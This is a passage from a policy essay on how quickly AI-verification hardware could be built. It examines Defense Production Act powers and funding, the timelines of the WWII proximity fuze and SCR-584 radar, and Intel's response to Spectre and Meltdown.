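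AI that finds flaws quickly is useful to attackers as well as testers. With an open design, such as the one Petrie and colleagues want for FlexHEG, both sides can search the same code. Testers can search first and fix what they find before tape-out, but attackers can then keep searching with better and better tools for as long as the chip is in use. A chip that ships in 2029 may have to withstand the AI models of 2033. Engineers could replace faulty firmware by then, but a flaw in the permanently stored code that checks the firmware would remain in every chip already sold.

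## What can government orders and money speed up?

Government orders can move a chip to the front of a queue, and money can pay for several attempts at once, but neither can easily make a company develop something it doesn't want to sell. The main American law for such orders and funding is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which works best on companies in the United States that already make what the government needs. The law is poorly suited to verification hardware because nobody yet sells a version that a rival state would trust, and most of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan and South Korea.

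### A law about to expire

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and put them first. Title III lets the government offer loans, subsidies and promises to buy, and Title VII protects companies from antitrust suits when they cooperate at the government's request. The original Act had four more powers, including one to requisition property, but Congress let them expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government therefore can't use the Act to take over a factory.

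Most of these powers expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record on GovInfo, moved the date from September 30. As of December 5, Congress had not extended them further.

A House bill would extend them to September 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but that the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The bill would also restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president who wanted a crash program could declare a national emergency, so the restriction would probably cause little delay.

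The Act has lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. But four of its sections never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, including those that provide antitrust protection and shield companies from lawsuits for obeying an order. During a lapse, an older law would still let the government prioritize some orders for the armed forces, though it might not cover chips that go to private AI companies.

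The Defense Department also can't use its funds to begin new production while the stopgap law is in force, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. To start now, a crash program would need an exception from Congress or money from another account.

### How a priority rating works

If the Defense Department wants 5,000 security chips from an American factory by June 30, 2027, it first has to show that the program serves national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential, and that defense needs can't be met otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips would easily count as scarce in late 2026. Verifying an arms-control agreement is a less obvious defense need, but recent presidents have read "national defense" broadly enough to include clean energy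 and natural gas pipelines.

The president has divided the rating power among departments. Commerce handles most industrial goods, including chips, and lets Defense, Energy and Homeland Security rate orders for programs they have approved. Other departments cover food, health supplies, transport and energy under similar rules. The Interior Department issued its own energy rules in December 2026. Willful violations are a crime, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026).

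The buyer then writes the rating into the contract, with a signature, a statement that the order is rated, and a delivery date. Under Commerce's rules, "as soon as possible" does not count as a date. A rating is either DO, which puts the order ahead of all unrated work, or DX, which puts it ahead of DO orders too. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of defense can approve a program for DX, and they rarely do. As secretary, Robert Gates approved it in 2007 for the mine-resistant trucks that American troops needed in Iraq.

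The factory has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, or 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it must rearrange its schedule as needed to meet the delivery date, even if that delays other customers' orders. It can't charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first.

If the factory needs masks, chemicals or testing from other companies to fill the order, it must also put the rating on its orders to them, and they must do the same with their suppliers. The rating normally covers only what goes into the product or gets used up in making it, so the factory has to ask for separate permission to prioritize an order for a new machine.

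A factory can refuse a rated order if the buyer won't accept the factory's usual terms, or if the factory doesn't supply the item. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must refuse the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It must also refuse a DO order that would delay rated work it has already accepted.

These rules limit what a rating can do for a crash program. A rating moves an order ahead of other customers' orders, but it can't shorten a process that takes eight weeks with no queue. And a company that has never sold a chip with a tamper-proof enclosure could reply that it doesn't supply one. The government would first have to negotiate a development contract, and could then use ratings to get parts for it.

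Title I also lets the government allocate goods, for example by telling companies to reserve part of their capacity for future orders. This could keep a few fast factory slots open before anyone had finished a design, but the government has used allocations far less than ratings.

### What ratings did for vaccine supplies

By December 2020, officials had used this system to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for COVID-19 vaccine companies, according to a February 2021 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The ratings let suppliers serve those companies before other customers.

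Shortages continued despite the priority ratings. One vaccine plant told the auditors it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. A rating moves a buyer ahead of others waiting for a scarce filter or chemical, but suppliers still have to make more of it to shorten the wait for everyone.

Giving vaccines priority disrupted treatment for other patients. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a disease that damages the eyes of people with thyroid problems. Catalent, the contractor that filled the vials, had to give Horizon's production slots to vaccines. Supplies did not resume until the following spring. In April 2021, the Serum Institute of India, a major vaccine maker, said that American restrictions were keeping it from getting materials. Two months later, the White House removed the priority ratings for three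 vaccines that US regulators had not authorised, so suppliers could decide which customers to serve first.

A verification program would displace much less while it was making samples, because its five-wafer lots would be a tiny part of a large factory's output. Volume production would mostly displace other AI chips. That would be expensive for their buyers, but governments that had just agreed to limit AI development might not mind slower deliveries.

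### How far an American order reaches

A rating binds companies operating in the United States, including subsidiaries of foreign firms. It has no legal force over a factory in another country, even when an American company places the order.

| Step | Where most of it happens | What an American rating could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and firmware | United States, with some teams abroad | Bind the company, but not force it to offer a new product |
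| Masks and wafers | Taiwan, with some production in Arizona | Bind TSMC's Arizona subsidiary only |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly South Korea | Bind Micron, the one American supplier, which makes much of its memory in Asia |
| Packaging | Mostly Taiwan | Very little until more American plants open |
| Machines for new factories | United States, Netherlands and Japan | Move an order forward at American machine makers, with special permission |

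The shortest schedule from tape-out to packaged samples is 82 days. If TSMC makes and packages the chip in Taiwan, almost none of that time is under American control. If TSMC makes the wafers in Arizona, a rating could apply to about 56 of those days. But TSMC's first Arizona factory uses a 4-nanometre process, so engineers would have to redo the layout of any chip designed for its newer processes. The finished wafers might also have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

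The government could get around part of this problem through Nvidia. TSMC doesn't have to obey a rating, but Nvidia does, and Nvidia already has large bookings at TSMC for wafers, packaging and hot lots (batches that skip the queue). If the government placed a rated order for an Nvidia chip, Nvidia could use those bookings to make that chip and deliver other chips later. This would work best for a modified version of an existing chip.

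Washington also has influence over TSMC through export controls. TSMC's factories use American machines, and since 2020 American rules have stopped it from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Washington can use such rules to block a customer's orders, but to get an order moved to the front, it would have to ask TSMC and Taiwan's government. For memory chips, it could start with the Pentagon's nonbinding arrangement with South Korea, under which each side can ask the other's companies to put defense orders first.

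A separate guarantee processor would be much easier to bring under American orders. It doesn't need the newest process or high-bandwidth memory, so an American factory could make it on an older line. A rating could then cover every step from the masks to the finished part. But Chinese inspectors may be especially suspicious of a security chip that an American factory made under Pentagon orders. A second version from a Chinese factory might ease that suspicion.

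### Loans and promised purchases

Title III is more useful when there is too little capacity. The government can lend a company money, guarantee a bank's loan, or promise to buy a fixed quantity if the product meets a specification. A purchase commitment suits verification hardware because private customers have little reason to order it. With a signed commitment, a small company could borrow to build a production line before it had any other buyers.

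The Congressional Research Service says purchases and subsidies that exceed $50 million for one industrial shortfall require an act of Congress, although the president can waive many of these requirements in a national emergency. At an illustrative price of $500 for a guarantee processor and its enclosure, an order for 100,000 would reach that limit, and equipping millions of chips would far exceed it.

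Congress has funded the Defense Production Act, but the administration has mostly chosen other uses for the money. A 2025 law set aside $1 billion, available until September 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. These total up to $592 million, and more is planned for a Texas refinery. The remaining $408 million would pay for roughly one leading-edge chip design.

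### Permission for rivals to cooperate

Competitors that divide up factory slots or agree on which features to sell can break antitrust law. Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement, and companies that follow it have a defense if someone sues them. Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) reported that President Trump took the first step toward such agreements for munitions in June 2026 by finding that conditions might pose a direct threat to national defense.

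Setting up such an agreement takes time even in an emergency. On March 27, 2020, Trump gave two departments the power to make these agreements for the pandemic, but the one on medical supplies didn't take effect until August 17. Officials had to hold meetings, and the attorney general had to find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. If a verification program needs this protection, it should start the paperwork at least five months ahead.

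A crash program might not need much antitrust protection for design work. Rival firms developed the Caliptra root of trust together without an emergency agreement, and existing law reduces the antitrust risk for research ventures that register with the government. The protection would matter more if the companies had to decide whose chips to delay.

### A very small field

The sums involved are small for a government but far larger than the field's current funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grantmaker, gave about $4.1 million for FlexHEG work in 2024, and Longview Philanthropy announced $2 to $10 million for hardware research in 2025. Designing one leading-edge chip costs more than $400 million, and the mask set costs over $30 million. The two years of grants total at most $14.1 million, less than half the cost of a mask set. The research program that Ammann and Dalrymple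 proposed would cost $30 million, about as much as one mask set.

Five competing designs would cost more than $2 billion. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for Defense Production Act work in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the designs would take about 7% of that request.

If each of the five teams had a 5% chance of avoiding a respin, as Siemens' survey suggests, and their failures were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one team avoided it. If a respin took five months, the four extra teams would save less than one month on average, at a cost of over $1.6 billion. If each team had a 20% chance, the extra teams would save a little over two months. The actual savings would be smaller, because teams that use the same design software and the same factory tend to run into the same problems.

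Parallel designs make more sense as insurance against choosing the wrong approach. Nobody knows which tamper-proof enclosure can resist a national laboratory. A program that spent two years on a single enclosure might lose that time if attackers broke it. Enclosures are also much cheaper to develop than leading-edge chips, so I expect money to be better spent on five enclosure teams than on five full chip designs.

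A crash program may have more trouble finding people than money. By an August 2026 estimate, barely 50 people were working on AI verification. A team of 20 engineers designing one new security block would take up 40% of the field. Even if the field doubled every six months, it would have only about 400 people after a year and a half, many of them new to the subject.

The engineers needed mostly work for chip firms, cloud companies and makers of payment cards. A government could offer high salaries, but it would be competing with employers that also pay in shares. Borrowing people is quicker than hiring them. During the pandemic, the Defense Department lent 16 quality-control staff to two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians who had to install equipment. The Defense Production Act also lets the government keep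 a reserve of industry executives it can call on, but joining is voluntary.

The AI Verification Consortium that the Institute for Progress proposed could make this kind of lending routine. A good precedent is Sematech, a research consortium that American chip firms formed in 1987 with about $100 million a year from the Pentagon. Its members sent many of their engineers to work there. For verification, the most useful people to lend would be those who already know how Nvidia's and AMD's security processors work.

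### What chip firms would want in return

Money can buy prototypes, test chips, emulators and priority at a factory. It can also buy packaging capacity, but the machines take a long time to arrive. It can't shorten reliability tests or replace Nvidia's consent to new firmware. Congress could require Nvidia to add a feature, but a company that objected could still work slowly and assign its less experienced engineers to the job.

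CNAS proposed a reward that needs no public money. Under an advance export market commitment, the government would promise to let companies sell chips with specified security features in markets that export controls otherwise close or restrict. Donors have made similar promises to buy future vaccines at a set price, but here the company would get permission to sell rather than a guaranteed buyer. Access to China could be worth far more to Nvidia than any development grant.

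Companies have to believe the promise for as long as the engineering takes. A company that started work in January 2027 might ship its first new silicon in 2029, when a different president will be in office. The reward also shrinks if the government opens the market to chips without new verification features. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue, and he didn't require a new verification feature.

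Chinese buyers would also have to want the chips, despite their government's worries about backdoors. An export commitment might therefore work sooner in places such as the Gulf states, where buyers want American chips and Washington mainly worries about smuggling. A commitment there would give Nvidia a reason to build location checks and tamper-evident hardware, but much less reason to build a chip that Chinese inspectors could trust.

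## What do the proximity fuze and wartime radar show about speed?

During the Second World War, the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell as it passes near its target, went from first experiments to combat in 29 months. The SCR-584, a radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns, took 39 months. Engineers had a test version of each working within a year, but needed more than another year to get it into the field. Like other American weapons programs of the war, both had manufacturers eager to help and users who badly wanted the results, and a verification program could not count on either.

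### A radio that could survive a gun

In 1940, a gun crew firing at an aircraft had to set each shell to explode after a certain number of seconds. If the setting was slightly wrong, the shell burst too early or too late to do any damage. Faster aircraft left crews less time to get the setting right, so ships relied on firing large numbers of shells, as Howeth (1963) explains in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*.

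The proximity fuze replaced the timer with a tiny radio set. Its transmitter sent out continuous waves, and an aircraft reflected some of them back. As the shell got closer, the reflection grew stronger and combined with the outgoing signal to make a ripple, which vacuum tubes amplified. About 70 feet from the target, according to *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), the ripple was strong enough to trigger an electronic switch, which released a stored charge that fired the detonator. The device had to fit into a space the size of a pint milk bottle, withstand a shock of 20,000 times the force of gravity in the gun barrel, and then spin about 500 times a second.

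In August 1940, the National Defense Research Committee, a new federal body that paid scientists to work on weapons, assigned the proximity fuze to Section T, a group under the physicist Merle Tuve. Henry Porter recalls in *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* that most people thought a radio could never survive being fired from a gun and that the group should settle for a fuze for rockets. Tuve wanted to check this first. One afternoon he asked a colleague, Richard Roberts, whether a glass tube could be made strong enough. That evening an old tube survived 8,000 g. The next morning another tube, attached to a lead sphere and dropped from the top of the cyclotron building, survived 20,000 g, according to the memoir *Richard Brooke Roberts*. These tests weakened the main objection to the project in less than a day.

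Section T and its partners also looked at fuzes that used light, sound, heat, magnetism or static electricity. They had almost finished a light-sensitive version by early 1941, but its cells couldn't withstand the spin, and it would have worked only in daylight. The Navy then told its contractors to concentrate on radio.

Engineers at several electronics firms made the first rugged tubes by hand. Section T fired the tubes straight up in shells, then dug the shells out with posthole diggers to see what had broken. A stress engineer who had just investigated the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge calculated how much shock different tube structures could take.

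The first complete fuzes mostly failed. In a test of ten in July 1941, Porter saw several duds, a few premature explosions and one proper burst as the shell neared the surface. On January 29, 1942, 52% of a batch from a pilot production line worked at the end of a five-mile flight. The Navy immediately ordered pilot production, and 70% worked in a later test. In August, the cruiser *Cleveland* fired the shells at radio-controlled target planes. Howeth, who was on board, says the ship destroyed all three available planes on the first day with four bursts. Porter remembers the trial continuing into the next morning, but both describe it as a clear success.

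Factories were making 500 fuzes a day by October 1942, and the Navy flew a tenth of each day's shipment back to Virginia for test firing. On January 5, 1943, the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber with its second salvo of shells with the new fuze. Howeth counts 36,300 five-inch anti-aircraft rounds for 1943. A quarter of them had proximity fuzes, and that quarter scored 51% of the hits, so a shell with the new fuze was about three times as likely to hit as one with a timer.

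By August 1945, American factories had made more than 22 million fuzes for about $1 billion, and the cost per fuze had fallen from $732 in 1942 to $18.

### Seven months to a prototype, 32 more to the battlefield

A radar sends out short pulses of radio waves and measures distance by timing the echoes. Shorter wavelengths give a narrower beam from an antenna of the same size, so they locate an aircraft more precisely. The US Army's Signal Corps tried waves a few centimetres long in the early 1930s but could generate only enough power to detect nearby targets.

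British physicists solved the power problem with the cavity magnetron, and a British mission brought one to the United States in September 1940. *Radar*, a 1945 official account by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, says that other known sources of such short waves gave only about a hundredth of the power an airborne radar needed. American firms soon copied the magnetron, and in early November the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened its Radiation Laboratory to build radars around it.

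The laboratory got its first echoes in January 1941 and flew a rough working model in a bomber in March. By the end of May, a prototype of the gun-aiming radar was tracking an aircraft automatically. But factories delivered no radar based on the new microwave work for operational use that year.

In February 1942, the team tested the gun-aiming radar in a trailer. On April 1, it demonstrated the radar with a Bell Laboratories computer that calculated where to point the guns. An order for more than 1,200 sets arrived the next day. The Army's Camp Evans laboratory in New Jersey then had to redesign the system to meet military specifications, according to the science museum InfoAge. The first production set was ready in May 1943. That August, the Army was still running approval tests on the first production models, according to a laboratory report published by InfoAge. The laboratory wanted to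 test another set from each main manufacturer in each of the next four months. Troops first used the radar, called the SCR-584, in combat in February 1944, at Anzio in Italy.

| Milestone | Proximity fuze | SCR-584 radar |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | August 1940 | November 1940 |
| First test that clearly worked | July 1941 (month 11) | May 1941 (month 7) |
| Decision to produce | January 1942 (month 17) | April 1942 (month 17) |
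| First production units | September 1942 (month 25) | May 1943 (month 30) |
| First combat use | January 1943 (month 29) | February 1944 (month 39) |

Both programs took about 17 months to reach a production decision. The fuze reached combat less than a year later, while the radar took another 22 months. One likely reason is that the fuze fitted a gun and shell the Navy already had. Section T designed it for the five-inch shell because that was the smallest one with room for the battery then available, so the first version didn't have to wait for a smaller battery. The SCR-584 radar filled a trailer, depended on a new computer, and was built by manufacturers still learning to make microwave equipment.

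The delay reduced the radar's value. By the time the sets arrived, German aircraft posed much less danger to American ground troops, and by the end of 1944 the Army had disbanded many of its anti-aircraft battalions, according to Tactical Notebook's *Repurposing Radar*. The radar was still very useful against the V-1 flying bombs that Germany began launching at London in June 1944.

A verification device that plugs into existing servers, such as a modified network card, shares the fuze's advantage of working with existing equipment. A new AI chip with its own enclosure is closer to the SCR-584. Ammann and Dalrymple's proposed program would stop at a mature prototype. The SCR-584 prototype took seven months to build, and getting from there to combat took more than four times as long. That ratio won't apply directly to chips, because a chip prototype takes far longer than seven months, but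 it is a good reason to bring in manufacturers before the prototype is finished.

Earlier radar projects give a rough idea of how much time urgency can save. The US Navy assigned an engineer to pulse radar in January 1934 and had a practical set on a battleship in December 1938, almost five years later. Britain, which felt more threatened, went from a written proposal in the winter of 1934–35 to five working coastal stations by March 1938, a little over three years later. Urgency can't explain the whole difference, since the British stations used huge masts on land and the Navy had to fit its radar on a ship.

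### Starting from a part that works

Tuve's group knew within a day that a glass tube might survive being fired from a gun, and the Radiation Laboratory started with a magnetron that already worked. Location checks and operating licences could similarly use security parts that Nvidia's chips already have.

A tamper-proof enclosure for an AI chip is more like microwave radar before the magnetron. Engineers know what the enclosure has to do, but nobody has shown that one can keep out attackers with the resources of a national laboratory. The Signal Corps spent several years without a good source of microwaves, and a larger factory order would not have produced one.

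But the Signal Corps built radars without waiting for the magnetron. These radars used longer waves, which made them less accurate but let them work with existing tubes, and many were in the field by the time Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. For verification, the equivalent would be to install tamper-evident seals and send inspectors while other teams work on enclosures that can do without them.

### Parallel designs and the problem of volume

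In a 1944 letter quoted in *APL and the VT Fuze*, Tuve wrote that all five companies competing to make tubes for Section T had produced ones that survived firing and worked in fuzes. But one company never got past laboratory production, despite two years of heavy spending on pilot lines. Two others peaked at 4,000 and 20,000 tubes a day. A fourth made two million tubes, but their quality was so uneven that the program set them aside. The fifth, evidently Sylvania, was making 260,000 a day. Howeth describes Sylvania as the only firm able to combine quality with quantity.

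If Tuve had backed one company after the firing tests, he would have had a four in five chance of picking one that couldn't supply the program. A crash program could make the same mistake with enclosures if five teams each built a box that keeps attackers out, since four of the boxes might need too much skilled handwork for any factory to make a million of them. The program should ask each team for a few hundred units early, even if attackers haven't finished testing the design.

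### Two days for a new tube, months for a new chip

At its busiest, Section T's test field fired and recovered more than 600 shells a day, with a record of 785 fired and 770 recovered. According to Porter, firing tests of successive versions were two days apart. In those two days, engineers examined the recovered parts, decided on a change, and telephoned the Crosley Corporation in Ohio, which set up its assembly line for the new version, built a batch and sent it to Washington. Other staff then put the fuzes into test shells and drove them to the field.

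A respin of an AI chip takes about five months even at top priority. On a two-day cycle, Section T could have tried about 75 versions in that time.

The main reason for the difference is that a vacuum tube is easier to modify than a chip. A tube is a small assembly of separate parts, so if a wire inside it broke, an engineer could thicken the wire or support it differently, build a few new tubes by hand and test-fire them. The rest of the fuze could stay the same as long as the new tube had similar electrical behaviour. On a chip, all the parts share one layout, so a small change can disturb the others, and engineers can't build one corrected chip at a workbench. Even a change to the wiring alone requires new masks and another wait while the factory makes the chips.

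Changing a tube could cause trouble too. Porter recalls that Section T once traced a run of failures to brittle glass, and another to large welding tabs that a manufacturer had added so its workers could see the filaments better. Constant test firing exposed such mistakes quickly, but chipmakers would probably discover a similar mistake only after finishing the whole batch.

The fuze tests were also easy to interpret, because a shell either burst near the water or it didn't, and a hundred shells gave a usable failure rate. By contrast, if hired attackers fail to break a security chip in three months, the chip may be secure or the attackers may have missed something, and repeating the test with the same people wouldn't show which.

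Parts of a verification program can still move at roughly Section T's pace. Programmers can test new firmware on an emulator the same day they write it, and a workshop can improve a dummy enclosure within weeks of attackers cutting it open. Silicon is the slow part, so a crash program should put as few new functions there as possible and the rest in firmware, circuit boards and enclosures.

### Which failures are acceptable

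Section T's initial goal was for half of its fuzes to work. That was acceptable because the new shell replaced a much worse one, though it would be too low for most products. The program was far stricter about safety, allowing no more than one explosion at the gun's muzzle per million rounds and X-raying sample safety switches after rough-handling tests.

Inspectors can also tolerate some failures in verification hardware. If a chip sometimes fails to answer a location check, they can ask again or visit the building. A convincing false answer is much worse and should get the kind of scrutiny that Section T gave to muzzle explosions. A crash program could release a first version sooner by accepting the tolerable failures for a while.

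The comparison does not hold when failures have a common cause. Fuzes usually failed independently of one another, but a design flaw in a security chip is present in every copy. An attacker who learned to forge one chip's report might be able to forge the reports of a million. Testing more identical chips would not make that less likely.

### Small runs and eager users

Engineers got early radars into use by building them in small numbers while factories prepared for larger orders. Around August 1, 1939, Britain's Air Ministry asked for radar to be installed in 30 aircraft within 30 days so that they could find enemy bombers at night. Four were ready when war broke out, and all 30 were ready before the end of September. In the United States, the National Defense Research Committee set up a workshop for small production runs in November 1941. Its first big order was for 50 harbor-defense radars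 based on a laboratory model, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy.

A workshop could assemble a few hundred modified network cards or sealed boxes from parts already on sale, though it could not hand-build a leading-edge processor. The parties to an agreement could try them in one data center in each country. Before anyone ordered a million, inspectors would learn how often the seals gave false alarms, and operators would learn how much the boxes interfered with repairs.

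The military was very keen to have the wartime devices. A naval officer told Porter that delays to the fuze were causing losses equivalent to a battleship every three months, a cruiser every month and 150 lives a day. He probably meant those figures to motivate the staff as much as to inform them, but the Navy did give the fuze top priority. The US Army asked for a million fuzes in September 1942, four months before one first shot down an enemy aircraft. More than 40 companies and universities had worked on the fuze by the trials of August 1942, according to Carnegie Science's *developing proximity fuze*.

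The owner of an AI chip gains little from a verification feature, and an owner who plans to cheat would want it to fail. Eager users also report faults, train staff and put up with early defects, which a reluctant owner might not do. A government could pay data centers to take part in the trials. That would help with companies, but not with a state that secretly hoped to keep some chips outside the agreement.

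The fuze was also useful in small quantities. A hundred of the new shells made a ship safer, and gunners could keep firing the old ones. Verification features can support an agreement only once nearly all the relevant chips have them. That would happen much later than the first chips with the features enter use, which is the equivalent of the fuze's first use in combat in January 1943.

### When the enemy can study the device

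The Allies kept the fuze out of much of the war because they feared what an enemy might learn from it. The British and American chiefs of staff banned it anywhere an enemy might recover an unexploded shell, which limited it to use over water and ruled it out for naval bombardment of enemy-held land. Planners also held it back from the Atlantic and Mediterranean for about six months because they thought Germany was more likely than Japan to detect its radio signals and find a way to jam them.

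The Allies relaxed the ban in the summer of 1944 to defend London against the V-1, with the guns firing out over the sea, and dropped it after using the fuze to defend Antwerp. Army artillery first used the fuze on a large scale against ground troops in December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, 23 months after the *Helena*'s first success. Porter describes earlier trials at Fort Bragg that had already shown how well the fuze worked over land, so permission for this use took longer than the engineering.

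Designers of verification hardware can't rely on secrecy in this way, because the other side will hold the chip and want to read its design. The hardware has to keep working after years of examination, which makes the engineering harder than it was for Section T, whose fuze could succeed because the enemy had never examined it. Allowing this examination may also lead to a ban of its own, if American officials don't want Chinese laboratories taking apart security hardware that also protects American data centers. A crash program could avoid some of these problems by using a separate security chip that shares no secrets with any other product, and by settling early on what each side may take apart.

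Radar designers faced an enemy who was already working to counter their equipment. Both sides learned to transmit noise on each other's radar frequencies and to drop strips of metal foil that looked like aircraft on a screen. Kuehl (1992), a history of this contest, describes military electronics as in its infancy when the war began and electronic warfare as a decisive part of the fighting by the end. By the time the SCR-584 reached Anzio, the Germans had learned to jam the Army's older, longer-wave gun radar. The new set worked at wavelengths that their jamming didn't cover, and the American Physical Society's short history, *Historic Site*, calls its arrival timely.

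The Allies' advantage lasted only until the enemy adapted, so radar laboratories kept working after each new model shipped. Manufacturers often had to make major changes in the middle of a production run because of what laboratories or troops had just learned. A chip firm can change firmware mid-production, but not circuits. A crash program should therefore keep its red team working after the first chips ship and start on the second version before anyone has broken the first.

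## What does the response to Spectre and Meltdown show about speed?

In June 2017, a Google researcher warned chipmakers about the first of the flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. Intel released firmware updates about seven months later, but told customers to stop installing them because some computers kept restarting. Corrected versions took two more months. Processors with fixes in the silicon came 15 to 22 months after the warning. These dates are a good guide to how quickly a company can fix chips it already makes for customers who want the fix. They are a weaker guide for verification features, which would be new functions that many owners would rather not have.

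### What the flaws were

A fast processor often doesn't yet have the result it needs to choose its next step. Rather than wait, it guesses and works ahead, which engineers call speculative execution. If the guess was wrong, it discards the extra work. But that work still changes the state of the chip, as Communications of the ACM explains, and a malicious program could use those changes to infer a password or an encryption key.

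Meltdown exposed the operating system's memory to ordinary programs, mostly on Intel chips. Spectre, which came in two variants, exposed the data of other programs on chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Cloud servers were especially at risk because several customers' programs can share one processor.

Nearly every processor of the previous few decades had flaws like Spectre and Meltdown. Yet Intel pointed out, in a statement printed by Horn (2018), that the affected chips were working as specified, so even a thorough check of the designs against their specifications would not have caught the problem. A security block on an AI chip could also meet its specification and still be insecure.

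### From warning to working firmware

Jann Horn of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. The team had thought Meltdown unlikely to work, but later tested it and reported it before the end of July.

*How Intel Is Moving From Software Fixes to Hardware Redesigns* (Pressman, 2018) reports that by early July the chipmakers had realised how widespread the problem was and convened groups to solve it. Ronak Singhal, who oversaw the architecture of Intel's processors, held a conference call every morning, sometimes for two hours, with offices in Oregon, California, Texas and Israel. The time differences let the work continue around the clock.

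Project Zero usually gives companies 90 days to release patches, so the deadline would have been August 30, 2017. It extended this to January 9, 2018 because the fixes were so complex, according to the companies' later answers to Congress, summarised in SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Outsiders then noticed that operating-system developers were preparing patches for what looked like serious processor flaws, so the announcement came early, on January 3, 216 days after Horn's report.

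Operating-system developers dealt with Meltdown by hiding almost all of the operating system's memory from ordinary programs. For one variant of Spectre, many computers also needed new microcode, the firmware inside a processor that controls how it carries out complex instructions. The new microcode gave operating systems commands for restricting or clearing the processor's guesses.

The big cloud companies had nearly finished protecting their machines by the time the public heard about the flaws. According to Fortune (2018), Amazon said that only a small single-digit percentage of its rented machines still lacked protection and that it would finish within hours. On January 4, Intel announced that it had already issued updates for most of the processor products it had introduced in the past five years, and that these updates made computers "immune" to both flaws. A week later, in *Security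 First Pledge*, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, promised updates for the rest by the end of January.

Intel missed that date because some computers froze or restarted after the update. On January 22, it told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the current versions, as Dark Reading's *Intel Says to Stop Applying Problematic Spectre, Meltdown Patch* (2018) reported. By then it had found the cause on two older processor families and begun sending partners a corrected version to test. Singhal told Pressman that the patches relied on techniques Intel had never used before in its software.

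Intel released the corrected microcode one processor family at a time. According to SecurityWeek's *Intel Shares Details on New CPUs With Spectre, Meltdown Protections*, it had released microcode for all affected processors from the past five years by March 15. That was 52 days after the withdrawal and six weeks later than Krzanich had promised.

| Date | What Intel's customers could get | Time since the first report |
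|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Operating-system changes and the first microcode, some of it faulty | 7 months |
| March 2018 | Corrected microcode for affected processors up to five years old | 9.5 months |
| August 2018 | First notebook processors with some fixes in silicon | 15 months |
| October 2018 | Desktop processors with some fixes in silicon (announced) | 16 months |
| April 2019 | Server processors with some fixes in silicon | 22 months |

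### Silicon fixes waited for the next product

Intel planned from the start to release software fixes first and change the silicon later. Its first notebook processors with silicon fixes, code-named Whiskey Lake, came out in August 2018. The server processors, Cascade Lake, were due in the last quarter of 2018, but Intel did not launch them until April 2, 2019.

Intel put the fixes into products it already planned to make. Cascade Lake was a refresh of the existing server family and used the same generation of manufacturing process, as AnandTech's *Intel Publishes Spectre & Meltdown Hardware Plans* noted when Intel announced the fixes. Cascade Lake belonged to a server platform that The Next Platform had first heard about in 2015, two years before Horn's report.

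Intel's desktop chips of October 2018 show how much depended on this timing. Intel was giving its mainstream models a new layout anyway, and the new masks let it include hardware fixes, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Discloses 9th Gen Core, Refreshes Core X, And Reintroduces STIM*. Shilov (2018), in *Intel’s New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*, and Digital Trends reported that more expensive models announced the same day reused an older design and still relied on software and firmware. Intel was therefore still introducing processors without any silicon fix sixteen months after the first report.

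Even Cascade Lake fixed only some of these flaws in silicon. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Cascade Lake Brings Hardware Mitigations, AI Acceleration, SCM Support* lists six flaws of this family known by then. The new silicon fully fixed two, Meltdown and a later flaw called Foreshadow. One variant of Spectre needed changes to both the hardware and the operating system, the other still depended entirely on software, and the remaining two flaws needed firmware.

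The silicon fix for Foreshadow came much sooner after discovery, but most of the work had probably started before anyone found the flaw. Researchers discovered Foreshadow in January 2018, when Intel was already redesigning the relevant part of the processor because of Meltdown, and Whiskey Lake was protected against it by August.

### What the patches cost

The first patches slowed computers by very different amounts. Pressman reported that most applications slowed by less than 10% in one test on a PC with a fairly recent Core i7 processor. Microsoft warned of a much larger slowdown on PCs with five-year-old Haswell processors running Windows 7 or 8. On business servers, the combined patches could slow some workloads by up to 10% and storage accesses by more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Unveils Cascade Lake, In-Silicon Spectre And Meltdown Mitigations*. Storage suffered because a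 program has to ask the operating system for each access, and hiding the operating system's memory slowed every such request.

Singhal said that moving the protections into hardware significantly reduced this slowdown. Until then, some customers went without full protection, which sometimes required turning off hyper-threading, a feature that lets one processor core work on two streams of instructions at once. According to The Next Platform, many companies left it on because nobody knew of any real attacks.

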